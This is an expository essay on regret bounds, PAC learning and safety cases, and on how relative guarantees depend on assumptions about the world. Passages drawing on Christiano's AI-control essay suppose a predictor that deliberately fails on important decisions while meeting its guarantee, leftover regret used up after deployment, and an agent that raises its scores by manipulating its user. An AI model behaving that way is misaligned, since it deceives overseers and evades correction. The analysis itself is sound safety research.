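# Relative guarantees and assumptions about the world in AI safety arguments

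## Two kinds of safety guarantee

A safety guarantee is a mathematical statement that limits how badly a system can perform. Mathematicians, statisticians and computer scientists have proved such statements about learning algorithms since at least the 1950s, and AI safety researchers now cite them, or try to prove new ones, as reasons to trust powerful AI systems. A relative guarantee limits how much worse a system does than a stated reference, such as a human expert or the best of a set of simple rules, while an absolute bound limits the error or harm itself. Absolute bounds usually depend on an assumption about the world that the proof does not establish.

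The difference matters most when somebody has to decide whether to use a system. Suppose a supplier of laboratory chemicals is considering an AI system that would approve or refuse about 100,000 customer orders a year. A wrong approval could give a dangerous precursor to someone who would misuse it, and a wrong refusal could delay a hospital's tests. The firm must decide whether to run the system for a year, and it can tolerate up to 100 wrong decisions in that time.

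For the most capable general-purpose AI, the ceiling might be far stricter. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative ceiling under which a system poses unacceptable risk if its chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more per year. Both ceilings are absolute limits, one on the number of errors and the other on the chance of a disaster, in one deployment over one year. To show that a system stays under such a ceiling, a mathematical argument has to bound that same quantity in that same deployment.

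A mathematical guarantee is conditional. If the premises hold, so does the conclusion, and whoever uses the proof has to establish the premises. A 2019 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog was titled *guarantee is another word for assumption*, which is about right for a large family of results. A comment on the post described a different sort of guarantee, that a certain way of combining the forecasts of several algorithms will not do much worse than the best of them. This kind of guarantee requires assuming very little about the world, but it doesn't specify how good the best algorithm will be.

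### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary is standard in textbooks such as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), *Understanding Machine Learning*. A learner is an algorithm that takes in examples and returns a rule for new cases. The supplier's examples might be past orders that chemists have labelled safe or dangerous. A loss is a number assigned to each outcome, with higher numbers for worse outcomes. Here it is one for a wrong decision and zero for a right one. The hypothesis class is the set of rules, or of theories about the world, that the learner considers. The supplier's might contain every rule that scores an order's contents and refuses the order when the score passes a threshold.

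A comparison class is the set of rules that the system is compared with in a relative guarantee. It is often the hypothesis class, but it can have a single member, such as the firm's senior chemist. Regret is the system's total loss minus the total loss of the best member of the comparison class, chosen with hindsight. If the system makes 450 wrong decisions and the best threshold rule would have made 400 on the same orders, the regret is 50.

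Data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when each case is a separate draw from one unchanging distribution, like repeated rolls of the same die. Exchangeability is weaker and requires only that every ordering of the data be equally likely. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because if the first card is an ace, the second is less likely to be one.

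Realizability is the assumption that the hypothesis class contains the true environment or a perfect predictor of it. For the supplier, this means that some threshold score perfectly separates dangerous orders from harmless ones. In Bayesian results, where the learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, it means that the true hypothesis starts with a probability above zero. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it meets in use, such as when the supplier starts selling in a new country.

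### The best rule's loss, plus regret

Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, introduces regret with a guessing game. In each round an adversary picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared difference. If the adversary drew the numbers independently from one fixed distribution, the best strategy would be to guess the mean every time, and a natural score would be how much the player's loss exceeds that strategy's. Orabona keeps this score but drops the assumption about where the numbers come from, so the player is compared with the single fixed guess that would have done best on the numbers that came up, which is their average.

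A simple strategy does well by this measure. The player guesses 0.5 first, and then always guesses the average of the numbers so far. Orabona proves that this strategy's regret over T rounds is at most 4 + 4 ln T, whatever the adversary does. The t-th number can move the running average by at most 1/t, so each guess is close to the average that includes that round's number, which is the best single guess for the rounds so far. The sum of these gaps grows only logarithmically with T. For 1,000 rounds the bound is about 32, or 0.03 a round.

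Suppose the player could face either of two adversaries. The first picks 0.7 every time, and the player misses by 0.2 in the first round and never again, for a total loss of 0.04. The second alternates between 0 and 1. The best fixed guess is then 0.5, which has a total loss of 250 over the 1,000 rounds, and the player's loss is about 252. Regret is small in both games, but the losses differ by a factor of several thousand, and the player cannot tell from the theorem which adversary it will face.

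This follows from an identity, which is just the definition of regret rearranged:

> loss of the system = loss of the best member of the comparison class + regret

A theorem can bound the second term, the regret, but the first term, the number of errors the best rule would make, depends on the world. Suppose a theorem caps the supplier's regret at 50. If the best threshold rule would make 30 wrong decisions over the year, the system makes at most 80 and stays under the ceiling of 100. If the best rule would make 400, the theorem allows the system to make up to 450. Jacob Steinhardt's essay *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* gives another example. Someone who sees other people's bets on a horse race before placing their own can do almost as well, over many races, as the best of the other bettors, without any model of the horses. However, they may still lose money if all the other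 bettors do.

The same split appears when a learner trains once on a sample and then stops. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David write the error of the learned rule as the sum of approximation error, which is the lowest error any rule in the class could reach, and estimation error, which is the excess due to having only a finite sample. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi describes regret as the online counterpart of estimation error in a foreword to Orabona's book. More data reduces the estimation error but not the approximation error. A bigger class can lower the approximation error, but it makes the best rule harder to find from the same data, so the designer cannot simply include every conceivable rule.

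A better learning algorithm can't avoid this problem either. The no-free-lunch theorem, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove for yes-or-no classification, covers any learner whose training set is smaller than half the number of possible cases. For each such learner, there is a distribution on which some rule makes no errors, but the learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of returning a rule that is wrong on at least an eighth of cases. The proof considers cases missing from the training data. For every possible world in which the learner labels such a case correctly, there is another with the same training data in which that label is wrong. Only prior knowledge about the task can rule out the second world.

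Getting an absolute bound from a relative guarantee requires knowing or assuming something about the comparator's loss. Realizability assumes that the best rule makes no errors, so a bound on regret is also a bound on loss. We could instead measure the comparator's loss by running the threshold rules on last year's orders, but the result applies to this year only if this year's orders resemble last year's.

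Occasionally the designer can pick a comparator whose loss is known in any world. If the supplier counted only dangerous approvals as losses, a rule that refuses every order would have zero loss, so a limit on regret against that rule would directly limit the harm. But a system that refused every order, including those from hospitals, would also satisfy the guarantee.

Another problem is that a cap on total loss doesn't determine where the errors fall, even with a good comparator. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives an example in *Online guarantees and AI control* of a predictor whose overall record is guaranteed to match that of any human. It predicts some trivial detail that looks random to people far better than they can, and each success leaves room for errors elsewhere. The predictor could then give completely wrong answers whenever a prediction feeds into an important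 decision. If the trivial details outnumber the important decisions, it can get every important one wrong and still meet the guarantee.

Christiano considers this behaviour very unnatural for a predictor, and the example only shows what the guarantee permits. It still matters for ceilings like the one-in-ten-million figure above, because they concern a single terrible event, and a loss that weights every prediction equally is a poor measure of that risk.

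### What a theorem bounds and what it assumes

Whether a theorem gives a relative guarantee or an absolute bound does not determine how much it assumes, so a relative guarantee can still depend on assumptions and an absolute bound may need few.

PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning has both kinds of guarantee. In the original version, if realizability holds and the learner receives enough i.i.d. examples, it returns, with high probability, a rule whose error is below a chosen small number. Agnostic PAC learning drops realizability and requires only that the learner's error be within a small margin of the best error in the class, however large that may be. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe the original requirement as small error "in absolute terms" and contrast it with the relative requirement of the agnostic version. They also note that the agnostic guarantee reduces to the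 original one when realizability holds. In that case, the best error in the class is zero.

But agnostic learning still assumes i.i.d. data, so its relative guarantee depends on an assumption about the world and can fail under distribution shift. When the supplier enters a new country, the learned rule may do much worse on the new orders than the best threshold rule would.

Christiano's essay comes closest to sorting guarantees this way. It separates a "batch" guarantee, which covers new cases from the training distribution, from an "online" guarantee, which covers any sequence of cases. Both are relative to a comparison class. Christiano prefers the online guarantee, arguing that data collected after training will normally come from a different distribution. The fuller division into relative guarantees and assumptions about the world is a tool for analysis, not an established taxonomy.

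Some regret bounds assume more than agnostic learning does. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) proves regret and PAC guarantees for a learner that makes repeated decisions and collects rewards. Both guarantees measure the shortfall from the best possible decision, and both assume that the learner's model class contains the true model of its environment.

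A forum essay, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, shows how much a guarantee can depend on that premise. It considers a learner whose hypothesis class contains only "bandits", environments in which each observation depends on the current action and chance, but not on the past. One policy takes a high-loss action as long as the observations alternate, and switches permanently to a low-loss action once the pattern breaks. The pattern is very unlikely to last in any bandit, so the policy's expected regret is very low in every environment in the class. But in a world where the observations always alternate, the policy takes the high-loss action forever.

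Even the least demanding results have a premise that is easy to miss. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that classical online learning is stateless, meaning that an action affects the payoff only in the current round. This may not be true of the supplier's customers. A buyer may return with a larger order after getting one through, or disguise the next attempt after a refusal, so the orders that arrive depend on the system's earlier decisions. A regret bound can still hold on the orders that came in, but the "best rule in hindsight" is best only for those orders, and a different rule would have led to different ones.

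*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen, Malkin and colleagues, 2025) gives an absolute guarantee, a bound on the probability that an AI system's action violates a safety specification. This is the probability under the true hypothesis about the world, which nobody knows. The bound holds only if that hypothesis had a positive prior probability.

| Result | What it bounds | What it assumes about the world |
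|---|---|---|
| Guessing game (Orabona) | Loss beyond that of the best fixed guess | Numbers lie between 0 and 1; any source |
| Agnostic PAC learning | Error beyond that of the best rule in the class | i.i.d. data |
| PAC learning | Error itself | i.i.d. data and realizability |
| Interactive decisions (Foster and colleagues) | Reward lost against the best decision | The class contains the true model |
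| Bayesian harm bound (Bengio and colleagues) | Probability of harm | The true hypothesis has positive prior probability |

### Where a theorem enters a safety case

In practice, nobody deploys a system because of a theorem alone. Several industries base the decision on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers and healthcare providers, among others, have since adopted them.

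Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objectives define what counts as safe enough, such as a yearly limit on harm. The arguments are the reasons the system meets those objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope is the set of conditions under which the safety case holds, including its assumptions. The system counts as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. The argument must be about outcomes, so listing the good practices a developer followed is not enough.

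In a safety case, a theorem is evidence for one claim among several. The supplier's top claim, that the system will make no more than 100 wrong decisions this year, rests on two others. The first is that regret will not exceed 50, which is supported by the proof together with some check that the running software implements the algorithm in the proof. The second is that the best threshold rule would make no more than 50 wrong decisions on this year's orders. The proof does not support this second claim, so the firm would need last year's records, reasons to think this year's orders will be similar, and some account of how buyers will respond to the system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses theory about training as the central evidence in a safety case for an AI research agent, and several of its claims also rest on assumptions that it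 lists as open problems.

Some premises may be nearly as hard to establish as safety itself. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned forum note on the Bayesian harm bound, argues that checking realizability for a system in open-ended use amounts to checking that its model of the world is adequate, which is much of what the bound was supposed to make unnecessary. That seems right for open-ended use, but the problem is smaller for the supplier, whose chemists can at least audit a sample of orders and count the mistakes.

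Premises can also stop being true. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release, whereas safety engineers maintain the argument from early design until the system is retired. The sketch by Buhl, Sett and colleagues partly accounts for change by allowing for one year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts around a model, and requiring a new safety case once that allowance runs out. If the supplier adds a product line, the regret theorem still holds, but last year's records no longer show how well the best threshold rule will do, so the firm has to gather new evidence.

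## Regret bounds and the best member of a class

A regret bound can also cover a learner that chooses among many rules. The standard algorithm for this is Hedge, or exponential weights, which *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) traces to Vovk in 1990, Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994, and Freund and Schapire in 1997. Researchers call the rules "experts", but an expert can be anything that gives an answer each round, such as a threshold rule, a trained model or a chemist.

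### How Hedge works

Suppose there are N experts and T rounds, and every loss lies between 0 and 1. Hedge gives each expert a starting weight of 1. In each round, it picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and uses that expert's answer. It then observes every expert's loss and multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × loss). The learning rate η is a positive number that the designer chooses. An expert with a total loss of L therefore has a weight of exp(−ηL).

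With 100 experts, 10,000 yes-or-no questions and a loss of 1 for each wrong answer, the learning rate that gives the best bound is about 0.061, so each error reduces an expert's weight by about 6%. An expert that has made ten more errors than another has a little over half the other's weight, and one that has made 100 more has about 0.2% of it.

The random choice is essential because an adversary could make a predictable learner wrong 10,000 times in a row. If one expert always answered "yes" and another always "no", one of them would be right at least half the time, so the learner's regret would be at least 5,000. An adversary facing Hedge may know all the weights, but it has to fix each round's losses before the random pick.

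### Why the bound holds on every sequence

Hedge's expected regret is at most √(T ln N / 2), a result that *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits to Freund and Schapire. The proof tracks the experts' total weight, W, which starts at N.

At the end, W is at least the weight of the best expert. If that expert's total loss is L\*, then W ≥ exp(−ηL\*).

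W also has an upper bound, which depends on Hedge's own loss. Each round multiplies W by the average of exp(−η × loss) over the experts, weighted by their selection probabilities. By Hoeffding's lemma, this average is at most exp(−ηm + η²/8), where m is the average loss under the same weights, which is Hedge's expected loss in that round. After T rounds, W ≤ N exp(−ηH + η²T/8), where H is Hedge's total expected loss.

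Combining the two limits and taking logarithms gives

> H − L\* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term arises because the learner doesn't know at the start which expert is best, and it shrinks as the learning rate increases. The second grows with the learning rate, because the learner reacts too strongly to individual rounds. Their sum is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), which makes the terms equal and gives a bound of √(T ln N / 2). *Prediction in Online Convex Optimization for Parametrizable Objective Functions* (2019) follows the same steps up to the choice of learning rate. A textbook, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), uses a cruder inequality in place of Hoeffding's lemma and gets a bound twice as large.

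With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 152. If the best expert errs 3,000 times, Hedge's expected number of errors is at most about 3,152. The actual number depends on the random picks, but with 99% probability it is no more than about 3,304. Over a million rounds the regret bound rises to about 1,517, a tenth as much per round. So if the best expert keeps erring 30% of the time, the guaranteed upper limit on Hedge's error rate falls toward 30% but never below it.

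*On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no algorithm can improve on the √(T ln N) rate in the worst case. Following whichever expert has done best so far can give constant regret on easy data, but it has no guarantee against an adversary.

This bound is too weak for the chemical supplier. With 100 threshold rules and 100,000 orders, it comes to about 480, well above the ceiling of 100 wrong decisions, even if the best rule makes no mistakes. A different version of the proof gives a tighter bound when the best rule makes few errors. If the designer sets η to 0.5 and replaces Hoeffding's lemma with a straight-line bound on the exponential, Hedge's expected errors are at most 1.27 times the best rule's errors, plus 12. That keeps the expected total under 100 as long as the best rule makes no more than 69 errors, but the firm still needs evidence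 that the best rule will do that well.

### When one expert is never wrong

Suppose now that one of the 100 experts never errs, though nobody knows which. The halving algorithm keeps a list of the experts who have made no mistakes so far and gives the answer most of them give. Whenever the algorithm is wrong, at least half the experts on the list were wrong too and are removed. Successive errors therefore cut the list from 100 to at most 50, 25, 12, 6, 3 and then 1, so the algorithm makes at most six errors, however many rounds there are.

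Here realizability has turned a relative guarantee into an absolute bound.

If the assumption is false, the list can become empty. The algorithm could then restart with all 100 experts. In each full pass through the list, the algorithm makes at most seven errors and every expert makes at least one, so if the best expert errs k times, the algorithm errs at most 7k + 6 times. This bound is tolerable if the best expert errs ten times, but it is useless if that expert errs 3,000 times, because it would then exceed the number of rounds.

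Some infinite classes also have a mistake bound, which is determined by their Littlestone dimension. This dimension is defined using trees in which each branching point is a case and the two branches are its possible labels. It is the depth of the largest complete tree in which, for every path from top to bottom, some rule in the class gives exactly the labels on that path. An adversary can walk down this tree, declaring each of the learner's answers wrong, and some rule in the class will still fit all the labels, so no learner can guarantee fewer errors than the dimension. Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm achieves this number. For each case, it groups the rules that fit all previous labels by the answer they give, then predicts the answer of the group with the larger dimension. A tree of depth d has 2^d paths, each of which needs its own rule, so a class of 100 rules has a dimension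 of at most six.

Suppose the supplier's scores are whole numbers from 1 to 99. There are then 100 possible thresholds, and an adversary can force six errors by always sending an order whose score is in the middle of the undecided range. If a score can be any real number, the adversary can always find another score in the middle, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. No algorithm can then guarantee a limit on its errors for every sequence, even though a perfect threshold exists. A PAC learner can still learn threshold rules, because i.i.d. orders are not chosen to fall in the undecided range.

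In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) apply these ideas to language models. They treat a model's response to a harmful request as a series of yes-or-no predictions about whether each token (a word or part of a word) belongs in the safest response available. They assume realizability, meaning that training has made the model able to produce that response. The best possible mistake bound is then the Littlestone dimension of the class of safe responses.

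That number, the Littlestone dimension, is hard to compute. Manurangsi and Rubinstein proved in 2017 that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it to within a constant factor for every class, even with a full table of the rules and their answers. Their proof depends on a widely used conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that someone who can only prompt a model, and does not know the safe responses, cannot predict how many mistakes it will make. They think this could be good for safety because attackers would face the same difficulty.

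The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. A developer may be unable to calculate the bound that a safety case would need, although the hardness result covers worst-case classes and does not show that any real model's safe responses form one. The base-2 logarithm of the number of responses in the class is always an easy upper limit, but it could be enormous. But an attacker does not need to know a Littlestone dimension to find a prompt that works. Spelda and Stritecky tried a few prompts on OpenAI and Google models. When they supplied a document containing the safe answer, they correctly predicted how the response would begin, but all the prompts concerned the same question.

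### When no expert is good enough

Hedge's regret guarantee does not protect against mistakes that all the experts share, because Hedge gives the experts' answer whenever they agree. If all 100 threshold rules would approve the same dangerous order, Hedge approves it too, and its regret does not rise.

An obvious response is to add more experts, which raises the regret bound only slowly because the bound depends on the logarithm of their number. Going from 100 experts to a million raises the bound over 10,000 rounds from 152 to about 263. If the class is too large, however, the bound becomes useless. The class of all possible answer sheets for 10,000 yes-or-no questions contains a perfect one, but it has 2^10,000 members, and the bound for a class that size is about 5,900 errors, more than the 5,000 expected from tossing a coin.

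Comparing Hedge with a single fixed expert can also hide a failure after the world changes. Suppose expert A is always right for the first 5,000 rounds and always wrong afterwards, expert B does the reverse, and the other 98 are always wrong. By the halfway point, nearly all of Hedge's weight is on A. B's weight takes almost 5,000 more rounds to catch up, and for nearly all of them Hedge gives the wrong answer while B gives the right one. The bound still holds because A and B each make 5,000 errors over the 10,000 rounds.

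A larger comparison class can fix the problem in this example. There are about 99 million strategies that follow one expert and switch once to another. If Hedge treats each of these strategies as an expert, the regret bound is about 303, and the strategy that switches from A to B halfway makes no errors. The designer has then assumed that a strategy with one switch will do well, which is an assumption about how the world changes.

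### What the learner has to observe

Hedge also requires feedback on how every expert did in every round. This is easy to get in weather forecasting, where tomorrow's weather shows which of today's forecasts were right. It's harder for the supplier, which may never find out whether an order it refused was harmless. *Online guarantees and AI control* makes the same distinction, noting that regret grows much faster with the number of strategies when a learner has to try a strategy to find out how good it is.

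A regret bound can be much larger when the algorithm observes only the loss of the action it took, as EXP3, a relative of Hedge, does. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) cites a bound of √(7Tk ln k) for EXP3, where T is the number of rounds and k is the number of actions. If each of the 100 experts counts as an action, the bound over 10,000 rounds is about 5,700, compared with 152 for Hedge.

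Late feedback can be worse still. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) describes an environment that tosses a series of fair coins. A forecaster must predict the first coin once, the second ten times, the third 100 times and so on, and makes all its predictions for a coin before learning how it landed. The right forecast is always 50%, which has a squared error of 0.25 each time. But the latest coin accounts for about nine-tenths of all the predictions so far. Whenever it lands heads, an expert that always predicts heads with certainty has an average squared error of at most 0.1, compared with 0.25 for the forecaster with the right probabilities.

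If the class also contains an expert that always predicts tails, no forecaster can guarantee that its average regret will go to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues propose an algorithm that compares experts only on widely spaced predictions. It converges to optimal forecasts on any subsequence where some expert is optimal. Assuming that such an expert exists is a form of realizability, and even with this assumption, the bounds on convergence time are very weak.

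### One terrible error in a good total

A cap on total loss doesn't determine where the errors fall. Giving the worst errors a higher loss doesn't solve this problem, because the bound grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. If the worst approval is a million times as bad as an ordinary mistake, the bound rises from 152 to 152 million ordinary mistakes, which equals the loss from 152 of the worst approvals.

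In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano suggests a partial fix for a predictor that does very well on trivial decisions but fails on important ones. The comparison class could include simple modifications of the predictor, such as a person who consults it but uses human judgment when a decision is important. That person would do as well as the predictor on trivial decisions and better on important ones, so the predictor would have positive regret.

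However, the repair works only if there are enough important decisions. If there are only 100 and the regret bound is 152, a predictor could fail on all of them and still satisfy the guarantee. Christiano calls the approach unsatisfying. Total loss is a more reasonable measure in low-stakes settings, where no small number of errors can do much damage.

### Regret left over after training

Training normally ends before deployment begins, but a regret bound covers both periods together. Under an FAQ about Christiano's research agenda, posted in July 2018, a commenter asked him what this meant for his plans. The commenter suggested that if total regret has a fixed limit, developers could use it all up in training, and the system would then do well on any case it met in deployment. Christiano replied that this was extremely infeasible because developers don't know the exact limit and can't find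 every possible mistake during training.

The commenter then raised the opposite problem. If a model finishes training with regret 1,000 below the limit, it could answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly and the theorem would still hold.

Christiano accepted this, but he had in mind a model that would repeatedly check whether another AI system was safe, by searching for inputs that would make that system behave badly. He needed the model to perform well only on average over the series of checks. If it might fail 1,000 times in a row, developers could run it 1,001 times, which would probably still be a tiny fraction of training. A model that failed 10% of the time would waste a tenth of the checks, but this would not mean that the system being checked was dangerous on a tenth of its inputs.

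This is a good answer when failed attempts have minor consequences and the comparator can do the checks. It doesn't help the supplier, which can't undo 1,000 wrong approvals by processing another order. The commenter also pointed out that when models are trained with human help, regret still allowed by the bound could occur after deployment, when human feedback might be too slow to correct it. Christiano agreed, and said this was true of any machine learning system. He thought it more likely than not that his method, if it worked at all, could reduce the human role to answering small questions or remove it entirely.

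Hedge has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If its regret is zero after 9,000 rounds, the bound still allows it to make 152 more errors than the best expert over the last 1,000 rounds. The bound allows even more if Hedge has so far done better than every expert.

### When the environment reacts

All these comparisons treat the sequence of cases as fixed, although buyers may react to the supplier's decisions. For example, approving one test order might lead buyers to place 50 dangerous orders, disguised well enough that every threshold rule would approve them. The system's regret on those 50 would be zero, even if refusing the test order would have prevented them.

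The usual measure, external regret, compares the system's loss with what a fixed action would have lost in each round, given what the system had actually done in earlier rounds. Arora and colleagues point out that this comparison describes an impossible situation, in which the adversary reacts to the system's actual actions while the system takes different ones. They prefer policy regret, which compares the system's loss with the loss from taking the fixed action in every round, with the adversary reacting to that action. The two measures agree if the adversary ignores the system's actions.

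A learner can even achieve low external regret by behaving badly. Suppose some action makes the adversary give every action a loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that kept taking that action would be "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad," as Arora and colleagues put it, but it would have almost no external regret because it would lose no more than those competitors.

They also prove that no learner can keep policy regret low against every adversary. Any learner must take some action in the first round with positive probability p. The adversary sets every loss in that round to 0 but makes this action a trap. If the learner takes it, the loss is 1 in every later round, whatever the learner does. Otherwise the loss stays at 0. The learner's expected loss is about pT, while always taking a different action would have led to no loss. The learner's external regret is zero, because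 all actions have the same loss in each round.

A learner can bound its policy regret if the adversary's reactions depend only on the learner's last few actions. The learner holds each action for a block of rounds longer than the adversary's memory and updates only at the end of the block. Most rounds in a block then show how the adversary responds to consistent use of that action. Arora and colleagues use this method to turn bounds on external regret into bounds on policy regret. With two actions, 10,000 rounds and an adversary that remembers only the previous action, EXP3's bound of about 312 on external regret becomes a bound of about 1,890 on policy regret. For the supplier, using this method would mean assuming that buyers' behaviour depends only on its recent decisions, which may not be true of a buyer who has already obtained a dangerous chemical.

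Minimizing one kind of regret can also make the other large. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) construct a game in which a player's reward depends on its previous two actions. If they were the same, the player earns 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If they were different, it earns nothing that round. A player who never switches earns the most in the long run and has no policy regret, but it has high external regret because in every round a single switch would have earned more. Any player with low external regret earns very little.

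The same work shows that this conflict disappears when both sides use stable no-regret algorithms, such as Hedge and EXP3, whose choices barely change if the opponent's last few moves are changed. Arora and colleagues argue that self-interested opponents are more realistic than ones who only want to inflict regret. This is plausible for many markets, but the theorem requires the opponent to use a stable no-regret algorithm. Self-interest alone does not guarantee that, for example when someone trying to obtain a nerve agent precursor may need to succeed only once.

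In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano considers an agent whose user scores its possible actions, which may affect the user's judgments as well as the world. One guarantee treats the scores as fixed, while the other, policy regret, lets them depend on what the agent does. Christiano thinks the first is more useful for controlling AI. A likely reason is that an agent trained to take its own influence into account could get better scores by changing the user's mind. Treating the scores as fixed removes this incentive, but the guarantee then doesn't cover harm the agent does by changing the situations it faces later.

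## PAC bounds, test counts and the shift to deployment

Hedge's regret bound holds for every sequence of cases but gives no guarantee of how well the best expert will do. PAC learning makes the stronger assumption that the data are i.i.d., which sometimes allows it to bound the error itself. Testing a system before release depends on the same assumption.

A PAC guarantee contains two small numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). The learned rule should be wrong on at most a share ε of new cases, and δ limits the probability that an unlucky training sample produces a worse rule. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the sample produces a rule with an error of 1% or less. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) describes this as "two layers of probability". The theorem puts no limit on the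 error of a rule learned from an unlucky sample, and the supplier, who has only one sample, cannot tell whether it is unlucky.

### How many examples a learner needs

Suppose a class has N rules, one of which is never wrong, and the learner returns any rule that makes no mistakes on m training examples. The learner fails only if some bad rule, meaning one with an error above ε, also gets every example right. A bad rule gets a single example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all m right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most exp(−εm). There are at most N bad rules, so the probability that any of them survives is at most N exp(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

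> m = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With a million rules, an error of 1% and 95% confidence, the learner needs about 1,700 examples. The proof uses the i.i.d. assumption twice. Independence allows the probabilities for separate examples to be multiplied, and the unchanging distribution means that a rule's probability of error is the same on new cases as on the cases used to test it.

If no rule is perfect, the learner can return the one with the fewest mistakes on the sample. This takes far more data, because a rule that errs 30% of the time is hard to tell from one that errs 31% of the time, whereas a single mistake is enough to expose a rule that is supposed to be perfect. By Hoeffding's inequality, a rule's error rate on the sample differs from its true error rate by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2 exp(−mε²/2). Adding this up over N rules gives

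> m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / ε²

which is about 350,000 examples for the same million rules, margin and confidence. All million estimates are then within half a percentage point of the truth. The rule that looks best can be at most one point worse than the rule that is best, since both estimates may be off by half a point.

Under realizability, 1,700 examples are enough to bound the error at 1%. Without it, 350,000 examples give a relative guarantee that the learned rule's error is at most one percentage point above the best rule's, so if the best rule errs 30% of the time, the learned rule may err 31% of the time. Halving ε, which is 1% here, doubles the number of examples needed under realizability and quadruples the number needed without it.

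The agnostic proof also supports an absolute bound, but only after training. If the learned rule is wrong on 0.4% of the 350,000 examples, its true error is at most 0.9%. Nobody could have guaranteed this bound in advance, because it depends on how good the best rule turned out to be. The theorem therefore gives the firm a relative guarantee before it looks at the data and an absolute one afterward.

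### Classes with infinitely many rules

Both formulas contain ln N, so they give no finite result for an infinite class. For yes-or-no rules, the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, can replace ln N. It is the size of the largest set of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. For any single order, some threshold rules approve it and others refuse it. But if two orders score 30 and 60, no threshold rule refuses the one that scores 30 and approves the one that scores 60. The VC dimension of threshold rules is therefore 1, even when their Littlestone dimension is infinite.

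A finite VC dimension makes a class learnable with or without realizability. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that if a class can be learned when it contains a perfect rule, it can also be learned when it doesn't. The method takes a sample of unlabelled cases and runs the realizable learner on every labelling that some rule in the class could produce. The best rule produces one of these labellings, so one of the resulting candidate rules is probably close to it. The method then picks the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on a fresh labelled sample. Threshold rules can produce only 1,001 labellings of 1,000 orders with different scores, but for richer classes the number can be enormous. Some classes that are easy to learn under realizability are computationally hard to learn without it.

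This equivalence is about whether learning is possible. It doesn't restore the absolute bound, because even the best rule in the class may make many mistakes.

Designers can also favour some rules over others. In the lecture notes *Nonuniform Learning* (2024), Sutherland gives each rule a weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and replaces ln N with ln(1/weight). One choice is to halve the weight for every extra bit needed to write the rule down. With 350,000 examples and 95% confidence, the learner's error is then at most about 1.5 percentage points above that of any 100-bit rule, and about 10 points above that of any 10,000-bit rule. The designer has to fix the language for writing rules before seeing the data. Sutherland compares this to a website that runs contests for the shortest program and by default bans languages invented after the contest began.

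PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to a learner that picks its rule at random from a distribution derived from the data. The designer chooses a prior distribution over the rules, and the bound adds a penalty for how far the learner's distribution moves from it. If the prior treats a million rules equally, a learner that settles on one of them has a penalty term of ln 1,000,000, or 13.8. A learner that spreads its choice evenly over 10,000 good rules has a term of ln 100, or 4.6. This can help with neural networks, where many slightly different settings may work about equally well. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's version, the penalty and the training error together limit the average error on new cases, so the bound is absolute. The prior does not have to include the true rule, and a poor prior only makes the bound looser, but the data must still be i.i.d.

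### Counting failures before release

Testing a fixed system before release gives the simplest PAC bound, with N equal to 1 because there is only one rule to check. If the system fails on a share p of cases, it passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n (since ln 20 ≈ 3). A developer who sees no failures in n tests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 95% refers to the testing procedure, which would catch a system with a higher failure rate at least that often.

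Dietrich and colleagues give the general formula for a test with any number of failures, and compare it with related methods such as conformal calibration. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and ten raise it to about 17/n. Dietrich and colleagues use the formula to check estimates of which states a moving system can reach, but it would work equally well for chemical orders. The formula gives an absolute bound that needs neither realizability nor a comparison class, but it does need test cases from the same distribution as the cases in use and a reliable way to recognise a failure.

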